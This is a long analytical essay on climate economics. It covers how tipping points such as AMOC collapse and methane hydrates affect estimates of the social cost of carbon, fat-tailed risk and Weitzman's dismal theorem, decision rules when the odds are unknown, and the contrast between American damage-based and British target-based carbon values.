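Of the effects these models leave out, the effect on food is the closest to having a price. Villellas describes a preprint by Rebecca Frank and colleagues at ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters. They took daily weather records from 2001 to 2020, adjusted them month by month to match a simulated collapse, and ran a crop model with the result. Live Science's *'There are no easy answers here'* reports that the circulation in the simulation weakened by about 60 per cent in a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation.

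Calories from wheat, maize and rice fell by 5.3 per cent worldwide, by 12.4 per cent in Canada, and by 16 to 19 per cent in Germany and Ukraine. The worldwide loss was 3.3 per cent if irrigated fields kept their water supply, and 13.7 per cent if irrigation failed everywhere, which the researchers consider unrealistic. In their most pessimistic market case, cereal prices rose by 40 per cent. The simulated cooling was at the mild end of recent estimates, so the losses could be larger.

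A conventional damage estimate might still be small. Suppose the world spends 1 per cent of its output on these grains, harvests fall by 5.3 per cent and prices rise by 40 per cent. Buyers lose the equivalent of about 0.4 per cent of output, but farmers who still have grain to sell gain about 0.3 per cent, leaving a net loss of only about 0.06 per cent. A model with one average consumer would include only that net loss, although a family that spends 40 per cent of its income on grain would need another 16 per cent of its income to buy the same amount. The harm from lost food therefore depends partly on who bears it, and adding a crop module to a model without poor households would leave out much of that harm.

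National figures have the same problem. In *Shifts in national land use and food production in Great Britain*, Ritchie, Smith and colleagues modelled British farming after an AMOC collapse. Farmers Weekly's *Crop yields could plummet if vital ocean current collapses* reports that the share of land suitable for crops could fall from 32 to 7 per cent, yet the net value of farming would drop by only £346 million a year, which is 10 per cent of that value and a tiny fraction of British output. The £346 million is a fair estimate of farmers' losses if Britain could import the missing food at ordinary prices, but a collapse would cut harvests in several exporting countries at the same time.

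Rainfall, sea level and storm tracks have no such estimates. Large changes in rainfall in either direction are likely to cost more than they save, because people chose their crops, drains and buildings to suit the present climate, though some places would gain. Dietz and colleagues add less productive seas to the list, as well as tipping systems that economists had not modelled at all, including the northern forests and the West African monsoon.

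### Methane hydrates are probably overpriced

Modelling the physics more accurately can also lower the estimated social cost of carbon. Methane hydrates add 13.1 per cent to that estimate in the main version of the model by Dietz and colleagues, more than any other tipping point. The hydrate module treats the release of methane as a sudden event that becomes more likely as the world warms.

*Fate of Dissolved Methane from Ocean Floor Seeps* estimates that methane hydrates hold about 1,800 billion tonnes of methane, 99 per cent of it in marine sediments. But heat takes a long time to reach them, and Global Tipping Points' *Methane hydrate destabilisation* (2023) concludes that substantial effects would take centuries to millennia. *Rapid de novo assembly of animal-microbe biofilter to mitigate seabed methane leakage* cites an estimate that hydrates would add 0.4 to 0.5°C to human-caused warming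 over thousands of years. Microbes and animals on the seabed consume some of the methane, and nobody knows how much of the rest would reach the air.

*Variations in deep-sea methane seepage linked to millennial-scale changes* uses sediments to reconstruct past methane emissions at a site almost 1,300 metres deep near Svalbard, in the Arctic. In past warming episodes, the bottom water warmed for between 500 and more than 1,000 years before emissions began to rise. Deep water is now warming about twice as fast as the average in those episodes, so the delay might be shorter.

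*Evidence for massive methane hydrate destabilization during the penultimate interglacial warming* finds a change in carbon isotopes, from the seabed to the surface, that fits a massive release of methane from hydrates more than 100,000 years ago. The isotopes also indicate that methane oxidised into carbon dioxide, a much weaker greenhouse gas. The study therefore supports the claim that warming can destabilise hydrates more strongly than the claim that a burst of methane would reach the air this century.

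The delay matters because of discounting. If a loss grows in step with the economy but starts 500 years later, it keeps less than 0.1 per cent of its present value at a discount rate of 3.7 per cent, and about 8 per cent at a rate of 2.5 per cent. If hydrates added almost nothing, the other seven tipping points would raise the social cost of carbon by about 11 per cent, to $58 a tonne instead of $65. The measure costing $60 a tonne in the earlier examples would then narrowly fail the cost-benefit test.

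Other sources of methane might make up some of the difference. Xinhua's *Thawing Siberia could undercut 20 percent of methane targets by 2050* (2026) reports that Siberia's yearly methane emissions rose by about 12 million tonnes between 2010 and 2023, because the ground became wetter in the west and wildfires increased in the east. Over a century, 12 million tonnes of methane warm the planet about as much as 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions. If emissions are high, the increase could cancel a fifth of the methane cuts needed to meet climate targets for 2050. Scientists can already measure methane from these wetlands and fires, so it is a better basis for a near-term estimate than a sudden release from the seabed.

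### Ordinary omissions can be larger

Models also leave out damage unrelated to any threshold. In the ocean study mentioned earlier, counting damage to the ocean raised the social cost of carbon by 91 per cent. The study includes lost fishing income and damage to ports, reefs and mangroves, as well as poorer nutrition, according to Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026).

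Part of this increase may be tipping damage counted as ocean damage. Warm-water coral reefs are among the systems that scientists are most confident can tip. The ocean study estimates the monetary cost of their decline, while the eight-part model has no reef module. Economists can therefore value the loss of a tipping system without modelling its threshold, but if they added a separate reef module to the ocean estimate, they would have to avoid counting the same reefs twice.

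Another omission is the difference in warming between seasons. Many studies project damage by adding a year's average warming to every day of that year. But summers in the northern mid-latitudes are warming faster than the annual average, as are winters at high latitudes. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper from November 2026, combined daily climate projections with data on temperature and growth from 1,659 regions. Accounting for seasonal differences lowered projected annual growth in mid-century by another 0.052 percentage points, about 16 per cent of the damage estimated by the usual method. The correction increases estimated damage in the mid-latitudes and reduces it at high latitudes.

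If that loss of growth lasted for thirty years, output would end up about 1.5 per cent lower, more than the 1 per cent loss that Dietz and colleagues attribute to eight tipping points at 3°C. Researchers have not settled whether effects on growth last that long. But they can remove the error worldwide simply by using average warming for each month instead of for the year. A modeller with limited time could remove more bias by doing this than by adding an AMOC module that covers only temperature.

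### When another module helps

Adding a tipping-point module to a model improves the estimate of the social cost of carbon only if the module's percentage change to that estimate has the same sign as the true change and is less than twice as large. Leaving the tipping point out gives an error as large as the true change, while including the module gives an error as large as the difference between the true change and the module's.

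The ice-sheet modules probably improve the estimate. They add 2.9 per cent to the total for West Antarctica and 1.8 per cent for Greenland. Both figures are likely to be too low, but they move the total in the right direction. The permafrost module adds 8.4 per cent, similar to the results of three published models, and improves the estimate unless the true figure is below 4.2 per cent. The hydrate module improves it only if the true figure is above about 6.5 per cent, which now looks doubtful at ordinary discount rates.

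The AMOC module lowers the social cost of carbon by 1.4 per cent, which improves the estimate only if a weaker circulation really lowers the cost by more than 0.7 per cent. If lost harvests and changed rainfall meant that it raised the cost by 5 per cent, leaving out the module would give an error of 5 percentage points and including it would give an error of 6.4. Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* calls estimates of this kind "somewhat faux-precise" but better than nothing. That is fair for ice sheets, but a module that covers only the beneficial part of a harmful change can make the estimate less accurate than having no module.

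Errors in separate modules can also cancel. If hydrates should add 1 per cent instead of 13.1, the missing effects would have to add more than about 12 percentage points for the total of 24.5 per cent to be an underestimate. They might well add that much, since they include most of the harm from losing the Amazon and the AMOC, but nobody has shown that they do. It is therefore plausible that models with tipping points are biased downwards for most of the individual systems, but less certain that they are for the total.

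If a table lists the AMOC as "included" when the figure covers only temperature, readers will assume that it also covers food and rainfall. Until economists have estimated the cost of those other effects, modellers could label the entry "temperature effects of a weaker AMOC" and report the total with and without it.

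## Extreme losses and unknown probabilities

The worst climate outcomes may be so bad that they dominate the expected cost however unlikely they are, and many have no agreed probability. Some economists conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails under these conditions, whether or not the model includes tipping points.

### A total that keeps growing

Marginal utility is the value of one more unit of consumption. Suppose it is 1/c², where c is consumption as a share of today's level. This is the same as setting η to 2 in the discounting formula. An extra unit is worth 1 at today's consumption, 100 to someone who has lost 90 per cent of it, and 10,000 to someone who has lost 99 per cent.

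If consumption were certain to stay at today's level, expected marginal utility would be 1. A 1 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent of consumption adds another 1, and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent adds 10. The table continues this pattern and compares it with one in which the probabilities fall faster as the losses grow.

| Share of consumption lost | Marginal utility afterwards | Chance, falling slowly | Amount added | Chance, falling fast | Amount added |
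|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

In the slow pattern, each loss is ten times less likely than the one above it but adds ten times as much, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. In the fast pattern, which is thin-tailed, the rows below the first add very little to the total.

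Expected marginal utility measures how much people should give up today to provide one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future, before discounting for time alone. If it is infinite, they should give up almost everything for any guaranteed future gain, and cost-benefit analysis can no longer rank policies.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change has a fat tail of this kind, and called the result the dismal theorem. It concerns y, the change in the logarithm of consumption between now and a date about two centuries ahead:

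y = μ + s · z.

Here μ is the average change, z is a random shock, and s sets the scale of the shocks. If people know s and the shocks follow a normal distribution, the tail is thin and expected marginal utility is finite. In practice, people have to estimate s from a limited record, which contains too few extreme events to rule out a large s.

Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two curves look almost the same in the middle, but in the tail of the Student-t, the probability of a collapse in consumption declines only as a power of the collapse's logarithmic size. Marginal utility rises exponentially with that size. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

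Weitzman does not suggest that society would pay an infinite amount. Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the total finite, but its size then depends on the minimum chosen. Expected marginal utility is about 12 if the slow pattern in the table stops at a 99 per cent loss, and about 112 if it stops at 99.9 per cent.

Weitzman derives the minimum from the value that society places on its own survival, expressed as a multiple of consumption. The multiple is roughly 100 for one person's life, and Weitzman tries 1,000 for civilisation, but nobody has good evidence for choosing between them. With a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe, society would give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk if the multiple is 1,000, and about 33 per cent if it is 100.

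In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) calls infinity a "side show". The more serious problem is that small, seemingly technical choices about the tail of the probability distribution can determine the result.

### A long tail without a tipping point

An ice sheet or ocean current isn't needed to produce a tail like this. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity may be enough. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, explains why with a formula from the climate scientists Roe and Baker. If a doubling would cause 1.2°C of warming without feedbacks, climate sensitivity is

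S = 1.2/(1 − f),

where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. Sensitivity is 3°C when f is 0.6, 4°C when it is 0.7, 6°C when it is 0.8 and 12°C when it is 0.9. An error of 0.1 in f therefore matters much more on the high side than on the low side.

Weitzman compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is 6 per cent with the fat tail and 2 per cent with the thin one. For at least 10°C, the figures are 1.4 per cent and less than one in a million. A policymaker who gives the two distributions equal credence should put the chance of at least 10°C at about 0.7 per cent, so even partial belief in the fat tail keeps the estimated risk far above the thin-tail figure.

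Tipping points can lengthen the tail further. Weitzman allows for carbon from permafrost and methane hydrates by adding 0.067, an estimate based on ice cores, to the feedback factor f. This raises a sensitivity of 7°C to about 11.5°C, and one of 10°C to about 22.6°C. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman does not consider how long these extra feedbacks would take. The evidence that hydrates respond over centuries to millennia supports the objection.

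This tail would be present whether a model included an AMOC module or left out every tipping point. Anyone who thinks that extreme warming should drive policy therefore has a reason for strict emission cuts that doesn't depend on modelling tipping points explicitly.

### When the total does settle

Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can matter a great deal but thinks that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus gives the example of a rule about how far from a geological fault people may build. Planners might choose 100 metres after considering earthquakes that happen once a century, then repeat the analysis with rarer ones. The best distance would normally soon stop changing, but under the dismal theorem it would keep growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, so there would be no best distance.

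Whether this happens depends on how quickly the probabilities fall compared with how quickly marginal utility rises. Suppose the chance of being left with less than a share x of consumption is proportional to xᵃ. Expected marginal utility is finite only if a is greater than η. In the slow pattern above, a is 1 and η is 2, so expected marginal utility diverges. Weitzman's tail is fatter still, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus sees no particular reason to accept that choice.

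To estimate a, Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. The estimate of a was 4.2 for all these disasters, but only about 2.3 or 2.4 for the most severe ones. If a were 4.2 for even the largest losses, the chance of a 90 per cent loss would be about 1 in 76,000, and such a loss would add only about 0.001 to expected marginal utility, compared with 1 in the table.

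Nordhaus concludes that if a is 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the total to diverge. The limit should be 3, because Nordhaus estimates a from a cumulative distribution but applies a formula meant for a probability density, whose exponent is one lower. The total still converges under every estimate of a if η is 2, but it would diverge under the estimates from the worst disasters if η is about 3, the risk aversion that Cai and colleagues used. The historical evidence is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. It also comes from single countries that could trade with a functioning world economy, which might not exist after a global catastrophe.

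Nordhaus also proposes an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the historical correlation between the two should overstate climate sensitivity. Even with this limit, the economic loss could still be intolerable. The version of DICE that Weitzman examined gives a loss of only 26 per cent of output at 12°C, but he cites a study in which warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that can kill within about six hours.

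The extreme tail matters for a policy decision only if the policy changes it. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies, so it shows that the expected loss could be infinite but not that any particular measure would reduce it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroid, for example, the damage it would do would be irrelevant to the choice between the available defences.

### Catastrophe as an insurance problem

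Insurance against a catastrophe can be worth many times the expected loss. If utility is −1/c, where c is consumption and starts at 1, a 1 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent of consumption lowers expected utility from −1 to −1.09, which is as bad as a certain loss of 8.3 per cent. The expected loss is only 0.9 per cent, so people would pay about nine times the expected loss to remove the risk. To remove a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent, they would pay 9 per cent of consumption, about ninety times the expected loss. Expected cost in dollars is therefore a poor guide to such risks, although expected utility can still be used to value them.

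Weitzman suggests that limiting greenhouse gases is mainly this kind of insurance. With the fat-tailed distribution, holding concentrations at 700 parts per million leaves a 3.2 per cent chance of eventual warming of at least 10°C. Holding them at 500 lowers the chance to 0.8 per cent. If such warming destroyed 90 per cent of consumption, the lower concentration would be worth about 17 per cent of consumption before discounting. With the thin-tailed distribution, it would be worth only about 1 per cent. Weitzman accepts that fat tails favour stronger policy but do not establish how much stronger it should be.

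Waiting to see how bad warming becomes is a weak substitute for insurance, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Weitzman cites calculations in which concentrations peak at 800 parts per million and emissions then stop completely. The concentration is still about 650 a century later and about 500 after a thousand years.

*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024) puts the insurance argument into a full economic model. A risk-averse planner makes a series of decisions between 2020 and 2250 and gradually learns how fragile the economy is. Early on, the planner must allow for many possible futures, including very damaging ones, so the best policy includes strict near-term emission cuts. The results depend heavily on the discount rate. At 2 per cent or less, the best policy keeps warming below 2°C in 2100, even with pessimistic assumptions about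 the cost of cutting emissions. The model allows for tipping points, but most of its uncertainty concerns ordinary damage.

#### Using a plausible catastrophe

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks that even a model like this conveys false precision. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he argues that nobody knows the right damage function, and that running a model thousands of times with invented probability distributions doesn't fix this. He suggests that economists and climate scientists instead agree on a few plausible catastrophes and their rough probabilities, then estimate the present value of avoiding them, B, and the total emission cuts required, ΔE. The social cost of carbon would be roughly B/ΔE.

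Pindyck imagines a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of output in fifty years, a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of losing half. The expected loss is 7.5 per cent. If the losses are permanent, world output is $85 trillion and grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 3.7 per cent, the present value of avoiding them, B, is about $160 trillion. If avoiding them requires emission cuts of 2,000 billion tonnes, the benefit is about $80 a tonne. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, it is about $500 a tonne.

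Expected loss is a reasonable guide to how bad catastrophes of this size are. With marginal utility of 1/c², Pindyck's gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about 10 per cent, not far above its expected loss of 7.5 per cent. Risk aversion matters far more when people might lose almost everything.

Pindyck's method doesn't require modelling a tipping point explicitly. A 30 per cent loss counts the same whether it comes from a change in an ocean current, high climate sensitivity or unexpectedly severe damage at moderate warming. Pindyck compares estimating the probability of such losses to assessing the danger of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts had no data to calculate the odds, but plausible estimates still helped them judge arms control agreements.

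The method has two weaknesses. First, Pindyck's objection to invented distributions also applies to an invented 5 per cent chance of losing half of output, although readers can see and challenge one number more easily than a large model. Second, B/ΔE is an average over all the emission cuts, so it can show that a large package is worthwhile but not where the cuts should stop.

### Deciding without agreed odds

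Calculating expected utility still requires probabilities, but under deep uncertainty a government might have only a range of them. In the earlier choice between a strict and a moderate policy, the strict one had an extra net cost of 3 per cent of output and was certain to prevent a 10 per cent loss from tipping. Suppose credible experts now put the chance of tipping under the moderate policy anywhere between 10 and 40 per cent. The expected loss under that policy is then between 1 and 4 per cent of output.

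| Decision rule | Calculation | Choice | Most the government would pay for the strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The average of 1% and 4% is 2.5% | Moderate | 2.5% |
| Weighted ambiguity aversion | With three-quarters of the weight on the pessimistic estimate, the loss is 3.25% | Strict | 3.25% |
| Worst case | The highest expected loss is 4% | Strict | 4% |
| Smallest regret | The strict policy could cost 2% more than the better choice, the moderate policy 1% more | Moderate | 2.5% |

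Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds, beyond a dislike of risk. Regret is the extra cost of a policy compared with the best choice for the true odds. If the chance of tipping is 10 per cent, a government that chose the strict policy has paid 3 per cent to avoid an expected loss of 1 per cent, so its regret is 2 per cent. An analyst could also ignore the probabilities and measure regret after the event. The strict policy's regret would then be 3 per cent if tipping would not have occurred even without it, and the moderate policy's would be 7 per cent if tipping occurred. This measure favours the strict policy because its greatest regret is smaller.

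Under every rule in the table, the strict policy is preferable if it costs less than 2.5 per cent of output, and the moderate policy is preferable if the strict one costs more than 4 per cent. The choice of rule therefore matters only when the strict policy's cost is between those figures. If avoiding ordinary damage already justifies the whole cost of the strict policy, a government doesn't need to choose a rule.

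Ambiguity aversion does not always favour stricter policy. Lemoine and Traeger use a smoother version, in which the planner gives extra weight to bad outcomes whose probabilities are poorly known. Giving less weight to futures without tipping can lower the optimal carbon tax, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does harm in those futures too, while the greater fear of tipping can raise it. In their numerical model, the net effect is a slightly higher tax.

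A newer estimate of how much unknown odds raise the social cost of carbon is larger. *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) finds that the social cost of carbon is 12 to 50 per cent higher when the planner does not know the odds of tipping than when the planner has complete information. If it were $100 with complete information, the $115 measure from the earlier examples would fail at the bottom of this range and pass at the top, while the $200 measure would fail throughout.

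For tipping points below 2.5°C of warming, the premium is $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon equivalent. If that unit means carbon rather than carbon dioxide, the premium is only about $5 to $11 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Discovering the tipping point early reduces the premium by 9 per cent, which would lower a 50 per cent premium to about 45 per cent. Titton concludes that emission cuts in the coming decades are crucial, because early discovery may help only moderately.

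*The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate* (Titton, 2024) shows one way that discovery might happen. In its model, the loss of reflective ice can tip the climate. Near the tipping point, unusually hot periods last longer. This could warn the planner, but the long hot periods also damage the economy.

#### How evidence changes beliefs

New evidence can affect policymakers differently depending on what they already believed. In *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (2026), Freeman, Groom and colleagues study two IPCC reports on climate sensitivity, the later of which gives a narrower likely range. A policymaker who simply adopted each report's estimates would be less willing to act after the later one, because very high sensitivity would seem less likely.

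A policymaker who combines the evidence with earlier beliefs might react in the opposite way. Suppose a sceptic thinks that climate sensitivity is about 2°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and a report puts it at 3°C. If the report's standard deviation is 1°C, the standard formula for combining two normal distributions raises the sceptic's estimate only to 2.2°C. If a later report has the same estimate but a standard deviation of 0.5°C, combining it with the original belief gives 2.5°C. The more precise report changes the sceptic's estimate more, even though it implies a lower probability of extreme warming. Freeman and colleagues find that someone who was unconvinced by the earlier IPCC report may therefore be more willing to invest in clean energy after the later one.

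This result concerns climate sensitivity, but the same reasoning could apply to tipping points. Better evidence about a threshold could reassure people who feared the worst and alarm those who assumed the system would never tip.

### Would this reasoning justify any precaution?

Nordhaus uses the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion to show the danger of taking infinite losses literally. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay the $10 trillion no matter how small the chance of impact. Weitzman also asks whether a "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress.

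A finite limit on the loss avoids this absurd result. If society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, and world output is $85 trillion, removing a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction is worth about $8.5 million, far less than $10 trillion. The worst-case rule also limits spending. In the table, it rejects any strict policy that costs more than 4 per cent of output. That limit would rise to 10 per cent if the range of credible probabilities included a 100 per cent chance of tipping, so a government has to justify the range it uses. If it included every imaginable probability, it could justify almost any measure that cost less than the loss it was meant to prevent.

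Weitzman also argues that people know more about some catastrophic risks than others. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from orbits and past collisions. An impact that happens on average once in 100 million years has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of occurring in the next two centuries. Weitzman puts the chance of 20°C of warming at about 1 per cent, but calls such figures "wildly uncertain". Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, 20°C of warming would still be about fifty times as likely as the asteroid impact. Some people also fear that genetically modified crops could cause a disaster, but Weitzman is reassured by the countless mutations that have already occurred in nature.

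The objection is strongest when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Weitzman accepts that people should weigh the extreme risks of nuclear power, geoengineering and buried carbon dioxide against those of warming. A government might approve solar geoengineering if it considered only the worst effects of warming, or ban it if it considered only the worst effects of geoengineering. To decide, it would need at least a rough idea of how likely each disaster is. Replacing a gas plant with a wind farm carries no comparable danger. A government could still spend too much on wind farms, but it could estimate that cost without knowing the odds of a catastrophe.

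## How governments set carbon values without modelling tipping points

A ministry deciding whether to fund a carbon-capture plant needs a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide now, whatever researchers later learn about the AMOC. Until 2025, the United States based this value on an estimate of the damage each tonne causes. The United Kingdom bases it on the cost of meeting its legal limit on emissions. Neither method explicitly models most tipping points.

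### The American method: damage per tonne

The *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the latest full estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put the social cost of carbon at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030, both in 2020 dollars.

The agency's economists began with projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300. They ran the emissions through FaIR, a simple climate model that imitates larger ones, with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide. They used three damage functions to estimate the monetary losses from the extra warming. Two add up losses in individual sectors, such as health and farming, and the third summarises older published estimates. Finally, they discounted the losses at rates that start at about 2 per cent and decline over time.

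For 2030, the three damage functions gave $233, $219 and $238 a tonne, and the official value of $230 is their rounded average. The close agreement is partly luck, because the two sector-by-sector models differ on where the damage occurs. One attributes $179 to health and $4 to agriculture, while the other attributes $104 to health and $103 to agriculture. The discount rate affects the result far more than the choice of damage function. A starting rate of 2.5 per cent lowers the 2030 value to $140, and a starting rate of 1.5 per cent raises it to $380.

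To judge a regulation, an analyst multiplies the tonnes of emissions it avoids each year by that year's carbon value, discounts the results to the present and compares the total with the regulation's cost.

#### Which tipping processes the estimate covers

| Process | Treatment in the 2023 estimate |
|---|---|
| Loss of Arctic sea ice, AMOC slowdown | Effects on temperature included implicitly, through the larger models that FaIR imitates |
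| Permafrost, Amazon dieback, Indian monsoon | Unclear how far the larger models capture them |
| Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets | Sea-level rise included; effect on temperature left out |
| Methane hydrates | Left out |
| Changes in rainfall and ecosystems after tipping | Left out |

The ice sheets receive the most detailed treatment but hardly affect the result. One damage function uses a sea-level model that omits the fastest known forms of Antarctic collapse. Seas rise by an average of 2 metres by 2300, and coastal damage adds $3 a tonne. Another uses a model that includes them, and coastal damage adds only $2 a tonne even though seas rise by 4 metres. Discounting partly explains why the ice sheets matter so little. The models also assume that people on every stretch of coast foresee the rise perfectly and choose the cheapest defence or retreat, which EPA admits is optimistic.

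The agency also chose not to add a general allowance for catastrophes or missing damage. The survey behind its third damage function includes a separate term for catastrophes, but the agency dropped that term because it came from five older studies that did not model tipping explicitly. The agency declined to add the 25 per cent that other economists often include for missing damage.

Earlier official estimates came closer to explicit modelling. They averaged three integrated assessment models, one of which, PAGE, included a "discontinuity" that could occur once warming passed a threshold between 2 and 4°C. The 2023 method replaced PAGE and no longer included this event. The official value still rose, from an interim figure of about $51 to $190, largely because of lower discount rates and newer damage studies. EPA describes including tipping points as a possible future improvement, citing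 Dietz and colleagues' finding that eight of them raise the estimate by 24.5 per cent, and says its own figures are likely underestimates.

### What the US government has done since January 2025

President Trump disbanded the working group behind the government-wide estimates in January 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. He expected such cases to be "few to none" (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). The guidance revoked the $190 value, according to Chemnick (2025) in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

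Clark argued that the uncertainties are too great, and that comparing a doubtful dollar figure with firmer costs would mislead the public. Some of the listed uncertainties are real, including the discount rate and future economic growth. Climate scientists have settled another, whether human emissions are changing the climate. The larger problem is that an analysis with no value for carbon treats the damage as zero, which is a worse estimate than any of the figures above. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule for this reason, writing that the value of cutting carbon emissions "is certainly not zero".

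In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and repealed the vehicle emission standards based on it. It published its analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), with the decision. The agency claimed that Americans would gain as much as $1 trillion, according to *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an August 2026 article from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. But the agency counted no climate damage, no harm from dirtier air and only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings. The first Trump administration had still used a social cost of carbon, though a much reduced one, according to E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*.

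Resources for the Future calculated that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. Manufacturers would gain $864 billion, but consumers would lose $170 billion because higher fuel bills would outweigh the savings from cheaper vehicles. Without climate damage, repeal would therefore produce a net gain of about $700 billion. If the calculation has no other large entries, climate damage must account for roughly $1.4 trillion. Repeal would then break even if the social cost of carbon were half as high, and any value above that would make it a loss. This result depends on counting ordinary climate damage, and including tipping points would probably only increase the loss.

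On 14 September 2026 the EPA also repealed most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to remove the rest. EPA (2026) says the repeal will save up to $310 billion. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued, according to *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026). In November, Resources for the Future estimated that the vehicle and power-plant repeals would together cause about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, besides the climate damage. In late October the administration announced plans to rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, according to *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026). The EPA had written its 2023 report to support those limits.

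### The British method: the cost of meeting a target

The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the UK government's impact assessments, explains in *Carbon valuation* (2025) that the UK bases its carbon values on abatement costs partly because the social cost of carbon relies on "highly uncertain damage estimates". Clark made much the same observation about damage estimates but told American agencies to use no value.

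The method starts with a legal target, which the Climate Change Act of 2008 set as a cut in Britain's emissions of at least 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050, according to the UK government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan*. In 2019 Parliament raised this to 100 per cent, or net zero, meaning that the country must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. Officials then rank the available emission cuts from cheapest to most expensive, and use the cost of the last one needed to meet the target as the value of every tonne.

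Suppose a country has to cut 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It can cut 30 million at £40 a tonne, another 20 million at £120 and another 20 million at £290. It needs the first two options and half of the third, so its carbon value is £290. If scientists discovered that the AMOC was twice as likely to collapse as they had thought, the value would stay at £290 until Parliament changed the target. If the cost of the third option fell to £180, the value would also fall to £180, although each tonne would do as much harm as before.

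Britain has set its values this way since 2009. *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions*, published by BEIS, the energy ministry at the time, lists changes in international targets among the main reasons for revising the values in 2021. The central value is £268.97 a tonne for 2024 and £294.50 for 2030, in 2022 prices, according to *Carbon and environmental valuation*, the documentation for a software package that reproduces the official series. The high value for 2024 is £403.45, 50% above the central value, which shows that abatement costs are uncertain too.

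These appraisal values differ from the price that British companies pay for permits to emit. The government publishes separate figures for permit prices, most recently in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025* (2026). A factory owner would use the permit price to predict the cost of the factory's emissions, while a ministry would use the higher appraisal value to decide whether a policy is worthwhile.

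### The argument over targets

Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor defend the use of targets in *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022). They think integrated assessment models are badly suited to losses that could be immense and whose probabilities nobody can estimate reliably. They would first set a limit on warming that keeps the worst risks low, then look for the best policies to meet it, including a carbon price. This resembles the insurance argument for strict emission cuts, with the target as the amount of cover.

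Noah Kaufman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon for setting carbon prices* (2020). A government chooses a net-zero date and an emissions path to reach it. It then uses an energy model to find the carbon prices that would keep the country on that path for the next decade or so, and repeats the exercise as costs change. The government doesn't need to estimate climate damage or guess the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions in 2050. For a net-zero date of 2050, they estimated US carbon prices of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030.

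Those prices are well below the EPA's values, so a target doesn't always lead to a higher value for carbon. They are low partly because Kaufman and colleagues assume that other policies, such as efficiency standards, will provide some of the emissions cuts. A government that used the same prices to judge those other policies would undervalue them.

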